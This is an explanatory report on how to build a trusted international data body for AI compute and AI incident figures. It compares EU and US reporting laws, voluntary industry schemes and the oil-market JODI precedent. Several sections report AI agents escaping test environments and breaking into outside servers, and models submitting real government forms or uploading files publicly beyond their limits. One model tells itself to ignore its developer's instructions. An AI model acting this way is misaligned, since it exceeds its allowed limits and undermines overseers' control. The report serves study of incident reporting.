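# How to design an international data body for AI compute and AI incidents that reporters and users both trust

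## What is a shared data body, and what must both sides believe about it?

An international data body collects figures from the companies and states that hold them and shares them with the people who rely on them. The oil market has the Joint Organisations Data Initiative (JODI), a database to which both producing and consuming countries contribute. Artificial intelligence (AI) has no equivalent. Public figures on how much computing capacity AI uses come largely from outside estimates, such as those of the research organisation Epoch AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich states, runs a monitor that searches the press for incidents of harm from AI systems. In both cases companies hold the best information, and the law requires only some of them to report some of it. Designing a data body for AI means finding terms on which those companies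 will hand the information over and outsiders will believe it.

### What such a body does

A shared data body does much of its work before it receives any figures. It has to decide what it wants to know and define it precisely enough that two companies with the same facts would fill in the form the same way. It then collects the forms and checks them by testing whether the parts add up, comparing them with last quarter's, and asking about any odd jumps. Finally, it publishes the results with an explanation of its methods. *Process Modeling*, a page from Insee, the French statistics office, describes statisticians' standard model of this process, which has eight phases. Three of them (specifying needs, designing and building) come before collection.

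International statisticians also have a code of conduct, the Committee for the Coordination of Statistical Activities' *Principles Governing International Statistical Activities*. The chief statisticians of United Nations agencies and related organisations endorsed it in 2005. Its principles include giving all users equal access, publicly documenting how a body edits the data countries send it, and clearly separating statistical comment from advocacy in publications.

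That last line separates a data body from a regulator, which makes rules and punishes those who break them. The difference affects what people are willing to report. Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed nine safety-critical US industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Regulators usually ran the compulsory schemes, while agencies with no power to punish generally ran the schemes meant for learning, and they could win more trust from reporters.

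An inspectorate goes and checks for itself, while a data body mostly works from what people send it, though it may compare that with other evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, is an inspectorate that checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An IAEA leaflet from the pandemic years shows the effort involved: 2,975 field verifications, 1,414 surveillance cameras, 25,600 seals and 858 staff.

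A scientific panel assesses existing research. One example is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel synthesises existing research and does not set rules or enforce standards. It therefore depends on figures that others produce.

One organisation can do several of these jobs. The IAEA carries out inspections and also runs three incident reporting systems, for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) argues that people should focus less on which existing institution AI should copy and more on which functions it needs. Microsoft has an interest in the answer because it would be a reporter, but the argument holds, since a company filling in a form needs to know whether its answers will be used for statistics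 or for prosecution.

### Reporters and users

A reporter is a company or state that supplies data to the body. For AI, the main reporters are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models; cloud operators, which own and rent out data centres; chip makers; and states, which run their own computers and may pass on figures from companies under their jurisdiction.

Their holdings overlap. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their capacity from firms such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google owns a great deal of capacity that its laboratory, Google DeepMind, cannot use because other firms rent it or other parts of the company need it. The same chip could therefore appear in the maker's sales, the cloud operator's inventory and the developer's account of what it uses, and a body that added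 the three together would count it three times.

There are also few reporters. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. This makes collection easy to organise, but if one company refuses to report, the data will have a large gap.

A user is anyone who relies on what the body puts out. Governments use such figures to plan power grids and write rules. Customers want to know how often a model they build on has failed elsewhere. Users also include third parties who never chose the AI system, such as the owner of a server that somebody else's AI agent damages. Nearly all countries lack a frontier developer, and they are users too. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites "recent estimates" that put 75 per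 cent of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers in the United States and 15 per cent in China. It describes most member states as dependent on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

A state can be both a reporter and a user. The United States would report on American data centres and use the Chinese figures, and it might well want more detail from China than it would give about itself.

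### Three measures of compute

AI compute is the computing capacity that companies and states use to train and run AI systems. It is measured in three units, with no simple conversion between them.

Because a new AI chip may do several times the work of an old one, Epoch AI counts chips in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia processor. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, puts the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. The conversion uses only one specification, and Epoch AI cautions that chips differ in their strengths and weaknesses.

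Another measure is electrical power. The chips in the same world total would draw over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. For a single site, the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Epoch AI gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts, or nearly 1.6 kilowatts each. The site figure is higher partly because it covers the whole data centre, and the chips are also of a different make. If a form asked only for "power", honest answers could differ by a factor of two.

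The remaining unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, in which people state the size of a training run. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) separates the quantity from the rate. FLOP is an amount of work; FLOP per second is the speed at which a machine does it. A machine that runs at one petaFLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP) per second does 86,400 petaFLOP in a day, because a day has 86,400 seconds. In general:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

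Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 model took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so a site the size of New Carlisle could in theory do that much computation in about four days at peak speed, or about two weeks at 30 per cent of peak. It might spend the rest of the year training other models or answering customers' questions, and its chip count would be the same either way.

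*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes estimating FLOP by measuring the chips' power draw over a period and multiplying by the operations they perform per unit of energy. But that efficiency varies with temperature, wear and workload, and the paper acknowledges that it is not straightforward to work out. The choice of unit also determines whom the body must ask for data. Chip makers know best how many chips they shipped, data centre operators know the power draw, and often only the developer knows how many FLOP went into a given model.

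### Incidents, near misses and the two kinds of report

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or did something it was not authorised to do. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a wrong drug dose that a nurse catches in time.

The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an "incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm of one of four kinds: injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a violation of human rights or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not is a "hazard", which includes near misses. Wei and Heim, by contrast, call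 both harm events and near misses incidents.

Including near misses greatly increases the number of incidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm, and less than 1 per cent did major harm. If AI incidents followed a similar pattern, a body that left out near misses would miss most of what there was to learn. A developer that counted them would also look far more dangerous than a rival that did not.

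Compute and incidents also call for different kinds of reporting. Compute suits a periodic statistic. Every operator reports the same quantity for the same date, and the body knows who should have answered, so it can see what is missing. The figures can be added into meaningful totals, and a late correction does little damage. Incidents call for event reports, which somebody files because something happened. Nobody knows in advance how many there should be, so a company that files none for a year may have had no incidents or may not have looked for them.

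An event report is also more like a description than a number. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* uses 29 criteria to describe incidents. The first account of an incident is often wrong. Wei and Heim suggest that for severe cases companies might send an early notice and amend it as they investigate. Adding up these reports gives the number of incidents reported, which may rise because systems got worse or because people became more honest.

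### What each side has to believe

"Trust" is too vague to design for because it covers at least seven beliefs, and a body can earn some of them while losing others.

| Who | Must believe that | What would shake the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Users | the figures are correct | a company reported 25,000 chips and an auditor finds 40,000 |
| Users | the figures are complete | a data centre or an incident comes to light that no report mentioned |
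| Users | reporters have not bent the figures | a definition changes after a large reporter lobbies for it |
| Reporters | users will read the figures fairly | the developer that reports the most near misses becomes "the most dangerous" in the press |
| Reporters | what the body promised to keep confidential stays so | a rival works out an expansion plan from a published table |
| Reporters | nobody will turn the figures against them | a report filed to help others learn turns up in a lawsuit |
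| Reporters | their rivals face the same demand | a competitor files nothing and loses nothing |

Correctness and completeness need separate evidence. Correctness is whether what a reporter stated is true, and the body can test it by starting from the statement. Completeness is whether the reporter stated everything it should have, so the body has to look for omissions without knowing whether there are any. Nuclear inspectors learned the difference from experience. The US Department of Energy's chronology (2021) records that the IAEA uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq in 1991, and that in 1995 its board reaffirmed that safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of what states declare. According to an article in the IAEA's Bulletin, inspectors traditionally began with correctness, and they cannot deal effectively with completeness without a high level of co-operation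 from the state. This is a problem for an AI data body, which would need co-operation from the reporters that have something to leave out.

Whether people believe that nobody has distorted the figures depends on what outsiders can see. The UN's scientific panel requires its members to disclose conflicts of interest, and the UN does not review its findings. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, still objected that the report left open how the panel's independence is "understood, secured and demonstrated". A data body that takes numbers from some of the world's richest companies should expect harder questions about its independence.

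*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the best list of reporters' worries, and several of its authors were at Google DeepMind, which would itself be a reporter. The paper names four things likely to put developers off reporting: leaking trade secrets, damage to reputation, legal liability, and exposing themselves while competitors stay out. These closely match the four beliefs in the table. The list is based on the authors' judgement rather than a survey, but company lawyers would probably agree with every item.

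Statistical codes address some of these worries. Under the international principles, organisations should respond to misuse of their statistics. The United Nations' *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, written for national offices, protect confidentiality by allowing individual data to be used only for statistical purposes. The international principles also permit use for "purposes mandated by legislation", which would concern a developer worried about liability.

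The harder problem is that what makes reporters trust the body can make users trust it less. Wei and Heim report that fear of being identified is a main reason individuals do not report incidents. They also note that anonymous reports may be less reliable and leave investigators with nobody to question.

The same thing can happen with compute. Suppose a data body publishes a quarterly total for each country, and users complain that they cannot test it. The body starts publishing every operator's chip count and power draw by site. Engineers find the numbers consistent with what they know of the local grid, and ministries begin to rely on them. But one operator, Alder, is halfway through filling a new site, and its rival Birch can now follow the progress every quarter. Alder's lawyers notice that the form covers only sites "in operation" and decide that the new site is still being tested, so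 Alder leaves its 80,000 chips out of the next return. Users now trust the total more than they did before, although it is no longer complete, because every figure that is published is still correct.

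## What is already reported about AI compute and AI incidents, and to whom?

Alder, Birch and the body they reported to are invented. Real companies already send official bodies some reports about AI, mostly about incidents. In July 2025, according to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union (EU) required companies to report incidents with general-purpose AI. California's law took effect in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

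Most of the voluntary schemes are more recent. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. These incidents, now called breakouts, prompted a rush of proposals for reporting future ones.

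These were the main duties and schemes at the end of 2026:

| Scheme and status | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | AI Office of the European Commission | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Nothing by right |
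| EU AI Act, Article 73 (postponed) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authorities | 2 to 15 days | Nothing by right |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Large frontier developers | Essentially the same as California | State authorities | 72 hours | In New York, a yearly report |
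| US federal practices of October 2026 (voluntary) | Organisations that train or test AI agents | Control incidents and near misses | Two federal centres for AI | None | Whatever the organisation releases |
| OpenAI's framework (voluntary) | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour by its models | The public | 6 or 12 business days; none for complex cases | Cases that OpenAI selects |
| SAFE (draft) | Members of the exchange | Unauthorised actions by AI agents, some near misses | The exchange | 4 business days | Preliminary report within 30 days, "when appropriate" |
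| EU AI Act, Article 52 (in force) | Developers of general-purpose models | That training has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | 2 weeks | A list of models |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive (in force) | Operators of data centres of 500 kilowatts or more | Energy and water use, among other things | An EU database | Yearly | Totals |

### Reporting to the EU

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" (text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*). Models with systemic risk are roughly those powerful enough to do harm on a large scale.

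A voluntary code of practice turns that phrase into deadlines, counted in days from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports a deadline of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm. The code also allows two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. X signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the deadlines. Meta did not sign, so it has the same duty to report but no fixed timetable.

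The Commission has also published a reporting form, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates to 4 November 2025. Filing it does not amount to an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That partly addresses the fear of liability that Kolt and colleagues listed, but the report could still be used in a lawsuit.

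Article 73 separately requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, to report to the national authorities that supervise product safety. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says this duty is meant to give early warning and make providers accountable. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from July 2026, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A new data body could therefore start before these reports do and influence what they look like.

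The breakouts led to the first serious use of the Article 55 channel. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, as officials confirmed in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. At the time, the Commission could not yet investigate or fine anyone under these rules, as its powers to do so began on 2 August 2026.

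Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) is the main source for what happened next. According to that report, the AI Office judged the documents that the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information. Constantin (2026) repeats this in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* without having verified it. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed in October that such requests had gone out, covering security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, but she did not name the recipients. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* adds that it is not publicly known whether the requests were simple letters or formal decisions, and that the Commission had not found a breach of the Act.

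The exchange took place out of public view. By the autumn the Commission had sent more than 30 requests for information on AI, on subjects from copyright to cybersecurity, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and a spokesman declined to describe the answers. The AI Office has around 125 staff, which a lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act considers far too few. The regulator can get information this way, but a researcher in Nairobi or a customer in Osaka learns only what journalists find out.

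### Reporting to American states

California's SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority that can act on it, such as the police.

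The Californian law has two features that a data body might copy. First, developers with revenue above $500 million must send the office a summary of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another schedule. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring regular safety reports. Second, the law exempts incident reports from public-records requests but requires the office to publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers may still be able to work out which one an entry describes.

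Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 set a shorter reporting deadline than California's law, 72 hours, but use essentially the same definition of an incident. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Fischer and Presta say Illinois' law also takes effect at the beginning of that year. At the end of 2026, California was therefore the only one of the three states where developers' duty to report was already in force.

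Congress might override all three. In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the draft combines transparency rules like those of California and New York with a three-year ban on state laws about how companies develop models. Transformer doubted that the bill would pass. OpenAI has since urged Congress to adopt national requirements that include incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. A data body that built its American figures on state filings would have to rebuild them if a federal law replaced the state laws.

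### Why the breakouts may not have counted

An event is a "serious incident" under the AI Act only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results, which DLA Piper (2025) sets out:

- somebody dies or suffers serious harm to their health;
- critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption;
- somebody infringes EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

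The law firm observes that many of these terms are vague or have no definition at all.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face hurt nobody, and the company is not critical infrastructure like a power grid. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions and, according to Hardwareluxx, found no effect on other models and datasets belonging to customers. The remaining possibility is harm to property, but someone would have to argue that a company's servers are property in the relevant sense and that a break-in the company could clean up did them serious harm.

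Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably excludes it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI did have to report it, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the code applies only to its signatories.

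OpenAI could also object that its agents were still in testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Four members of the European Parliament complained that the exemption leaves Europeans unprotected. According to the New Indian Express article, a Commission spokesman replied that the law applies from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. No court has yet endorsed this reading, but it is sensible, since an agent that has escaped onto the open internet is operating in the real world whatever its developer intended.

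California's definition is narrower. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a model deceives its own developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

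"Catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

Only the clause on deception comes close to covering the breakouts. The Hugging Face agents were taking a test of hacking skill, so a lawyer could argue that the exception for tests of deception does not apply. But someone would still have to conclude that the event showed a materially higher risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage, and an employee of the developer makes that judgement first. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout has clearly met the threshold.

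TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. Roughly half of the actions reached an outside party. The author's tally of cases is over 80, but it is harder to check and comes from someone who sells protection against them. Yet a data body that collected only what these laws clearly require could have finished 2026 with no incidents on record.

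### The US government's process

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report a breakout. On 4 October 2026 President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, "super intelligence" being his administration's term for AI. Days later the task force described incident reporting as a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, a secondhand account, notes that this duty came with no mechanism for monitoring compliance and no stated penalty.

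The task force then asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The choice of a defence official matters to a data body because it suggests that the government sees these reports as security information and would share them sparingly. The task force has until 1 February 2027, a period of 120 days, to make its recommendations. Its head, Jay Clayton, has said that it is considering a mandatory duty, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. His deputy, Scott Kupor, wants the government to be able to check what companies claim, and said "We're not just going to sit around and wait" in an interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

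On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, issued more concrete guidance with CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA). The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test AI agents, and it defines a "control incident", which the statutes do not. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set to define the task or preserve human oversight. A near miss is an event that fell short of this but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

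The definition does not depend on harm, so it covers events that the laws miss. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. Between May and August 2026, Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way. The department processed none of them, and nobody had broken into anything. These filings would be hard to fit into California's four categories, but Hoefer thinks they look much like a control incident.

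The definition also excludes cases where an outsider hijacks an agent by planting instructions in a web page it reads. The agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so they do not consider the event primarily a control incident. This makes sense for a developer that wants to know whether its model misbehaved on its own, but the difference matters little to the owner of a damaged server. A body that serves both would need to record both kinds of event and label them.

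The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says that after an incident, a company should first meet its legal duties and notify those affected. The agencies then invite it to share details of control incidents and near misses with the AI centres at NIST and the NSA. The company should also tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. The practices set no deadline in days and do not promise a public count of the reports received.

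NIST plans to examine how information-sharing and reporting need to work for AI, and to rewrite its general guide to incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The new guide may have one part on attacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction. An international body would do well to settle its own definitions before two or three countries fix theirs.

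### What companies offer by themselves

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes formal reports to a designated authority from information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Companies have been more willing to share information than to make formal reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, runs an information-sharing exchange for its members.

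OpenAI went further on 16 September 2026 and published a framework for disclosing "misalignment", defined broadly as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee may flag a case, and senior safety and alignment staff then decide whether to investigate and whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, while complex cases have no time limit.

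It released six cases with the framework. In one, from April 2026, a group of agents had to complete a workbook using only local files. When they had trouble passing files to one another, one agent uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link. In another, The Indian Express reports, a model being tested told itself to ignore its developer's instructions and take on a new persona. No law would have made these cases public, and they are useful to anyone who builds similar systems.

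The framework is much weaker as a source of statistics. OpenAI chooses what to publish, and it warned that the six cases should not be taken as evidence of how often such behaviour occurs. Cases that may require a broader safety review or notification of a third party also go on the track without a deadline, although outsiders would most want to hear about these quickly.

OpenAI justified the framework by saying there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web objected that the company had already signed one, the EU code, which sets deadlines. Both are partly right. The code covers serious incidents, and a model making up a citation is far too minor to count as one. But some of what OpenAI calls misalignment could also be a serious incident, and the company had already agreed to deadlines for reporting those cases.

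The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would take the decision away from individual companies. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and others drafted it, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened it for comment on 4 August. SAFE is modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme that NASA runs for American aviation. Members would report when an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it should not. They would also report certain near misses.

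Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* gives the timetable:

1. Tell the affected organisations as soon as possible.
2. File a confidential report with the exchange within four business days.
3. Publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, when appropriate.
4. Provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

Cybersecurity Dive also mentions a 72-hour deadline for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. Governments could join as "non-controlling observers".

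The draft sensibly rules out one likely excuse for not reporting, which is that the model believed its target was simulated. Anthropic's models, for example, had been told that they were in an offline simulation when they broke into live systems. SAFE is weaker on what a company gets in return, because it has no formal safe harbour, meaning a legal promise that nobody will use a good-faith report to punish the company that filed it. Its sponsors rely instead on cybersecurity firms' established habit of sharing. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback".

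There may be little pushback because the companies with the most to disclose are outside the alliance behind the draft. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the incidents that prompted the draft, were not members when Cybersecurity Dive reported on it in August. Hugging Face, which is a member and was a victim, might still report their incidents to the exchange. SAFE was last known to be a draft open for comment.

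### The OECD's framework and monitor

The OECD's common reporting framework, with its 29 criteria, is the closest thing to an international incident reporting form. It lets countries describe incidents in the same way while adapting their responses to their own laws. Using it is voluntary, and it sets no deadline, but the European Commission says it wants its Article 73 reporting to align with the framework and with the OECD's incident monitor. If it succeeds, reports from 27 countries could go into an international database with little reformatting.

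Unlike a legal register, the monitor does not depend on companies reporting their own incidents, and it covers countries that have no reporting law. But it includes an incident only once journalists have written about it. Anthropic's visa applications began in May 2026 but did not become news until October, so a monitor of this kind could not have picked them up for five months. Its totals also rise and fall with newspapers' interest in AI incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, an editor would probably run a story about a stray agent that they would have ignored a year earlier.

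### Compute

Governments ask for much less information about compute. The clearest reporting requirement is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will.

The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is low by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times as much. A site with 700,000 H100-equivalents running at 30 per cent of peak does about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second and would reach the threshold in under seven hours. Every frontier developer that sells in Europe should therefore have had something to notify.

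A notification, however, is a single event and does not lead to a running total. The Commission can find out more by requesting the model's technical documentation, which must state the computing resources used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but does not require it to publish their FLOP.

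The United States came close to requiring regular reports on AI compute. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and any computing cluster with a peak above 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit peak. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls within the Commerce Department, proposed to collect this information every quarter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau never finalized its proposal. The plan is still worth studying because it covered clusters as well as models. A cluster exists before anyone trains a model on it, so the reports would have shown the government new capacity as companies added it.

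California kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but uses it only to decide which developers its law covers. A developer must know whether it has passed the threshold but does not have to report its number of operations to the state.

Energy reporting covers compute indirectly. Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power report their energy and water use every year, and the public sees totals. At the New Carlisle site's 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, 500 kilowatts would power only about 300 H100-equivalents, so every important AI data centre in the EU is above the threshold. But the form does not separate AI chips from other servers, and most of the world's AI computing takes place outside the EU. In the United States, seven large technology companies signed a pledge in March 2026 to pay for the power their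 data centres need. The pledge concerns payment rather than reporting, and according to MeriTalk it imposes no binding federal requirement.

### What no official body collects

No official body publishes a count of the AI chips that each company or country has, and none is known to collect one worldwide. Customs offices record the value of processors that cross a border, but that value is a poor guide to their performance and doesn't show who ends up using them.

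No official figure shows how the chips are used, either. The EU's threshold concerns training, so a company that doubles the computing power it uses to answer customers' questions, or runs thousands of agents on its own research, has no new FLOP figure to report. The July attack came from agents that OpenAI was running in a test, so people interested in incidents would want to know how much computing power goes to running models as well as training them.

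None of the laws described here requires developers to report regularly how much activity lies behind their incidents, such as how many tests they ran or how many hours their agents worked. Anthropic once volunteered such a number, saying it found its three break-ins by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs, or about one for every 47,000. An official register would show the same count for a developer that reported three break-ins in 1,000 runs.

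## How did oil producers and consumers come to share one database?

Oil statistics in the 1990s were better than AI statistics are now, but producers and consumers had no shared database. Several international organisations collected figures, each from its own members and under its own definitions. Oil prices swung unusually widely at the end of the decade, and energy ministers decided that poor data was partly to blame. According to JODI's *Joint Oil Data Initiative Manual* (2006), political tension and economic shocks also played a part, so better statistics could only have solved part of the problem.

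The ministers took up the problem in Riyadh in 2000, at the International Energy Forum (IEF), where energy ministers from producing and consuming countries meet. Its members include countries from the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which represents producers, and from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which mostly rich consuming countries set up in 1974. The IEA is separate from the IAEA, which carries out nuclear inspections. The IEA's *International Energy Forum* adds that China, India and Russia, which belong to neither group, also take part. The ministers called for a global response to the lack of data and left the international organisations to work out what it should be.

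### A trial before a database

In April 2001, six organisations launched the Joint Oil Data Exercise: OPEC, the IEA, Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), the EU's statistical office Eurostat, the Latin American Energy Organisation (OLADE) and the United Nations Statistics Division. JODI's *History* says they set out to make people in the oil market aware of the problem and to learn what state their members' data was in, not to build a database. They sent their members the same short monthly questionnaire to see who could fill it in.

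Within six months, 55 countries were taking part. After a year, there were more than 70, representing 90 per cent of the world's oil supply and demand. Ministers backed the work again at Osaka in 2002, and the exercise became a permanent initiative in 2003. A JODI conference in October 2004 recommended opening the figures to everyone. The IEF's secretariat took over as coordinator in January 2005, and King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia launched the public database in Riyadh that November.

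Asking for data first and proposing publication later made taking part less risky for governments. A government invited to join a public database in 2001 would have had to decide whether rivals and traders should see its output and stocks every month, indefinitely. The exercise only required it to try filling in a form. Even a half-empty form was useful, because the organisers wanted to know where the data was poor. By the time they proposed publication, many countries had been sending figures for years, so a government that objected would have had to withdraw rather than decline to join.

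The trial also gave the organisers time to lower users' expectations. JODI admits they opened the database knowing that "users might be disappointed", because some figures were missing and others were not very good.

JODI's partners used the same approach for natural gas. They began an exercise in 2009 and made it permanent in October 2012. In January 2013 they opened a test version of the gas database only to countries that were submitting gas data. Between November 2012 and April 2013 the number of participants rose from 52 to 69. Early access may have helped, although ministers were also pressing countries to join. The partners then agreed to finish a manual, train national statisticians and bring in more producing and consuming countries before the public launch. The database opened in May 2014 with 77 participants. JODI also ran a two-year trial of a longer oil questionnaire.

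With all this caution, it took four and a half years to get from the first forms to a public database for oil, and about five years for gas.

### From the form to the published figure

The original oil form had 42 cells, with seven rows for crude oil, five fuels and a total for all oil products, and six columns for production, imports, exports, changes in stocks, closing stocks and demand. A national authority fills it in by the 25th of each month. One sheet covers the previous month and another the month before that, so every month gets an early figure and then a corrected one. In 2006, for example, if an oil field's stock figure had not arrived, Norway's statistical office entered the average of the last five months and replaced it a month later.

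The organisations found it harder to agree on common definitions than on a common form. A working group exchanged hundreds of emails on the definition of crude oil production alone and reached no conclusion. The organisations therefore printed all their definitions side by side in the manual and told most countries to follow their own organisation's. The differences were usually small, but only the UN Statistics Division counted oil extracted from shale and bituminous sand as crude oil. In de Caux (2017), a set of BP slides, "demand" could still mean either sales or total primary consumption.

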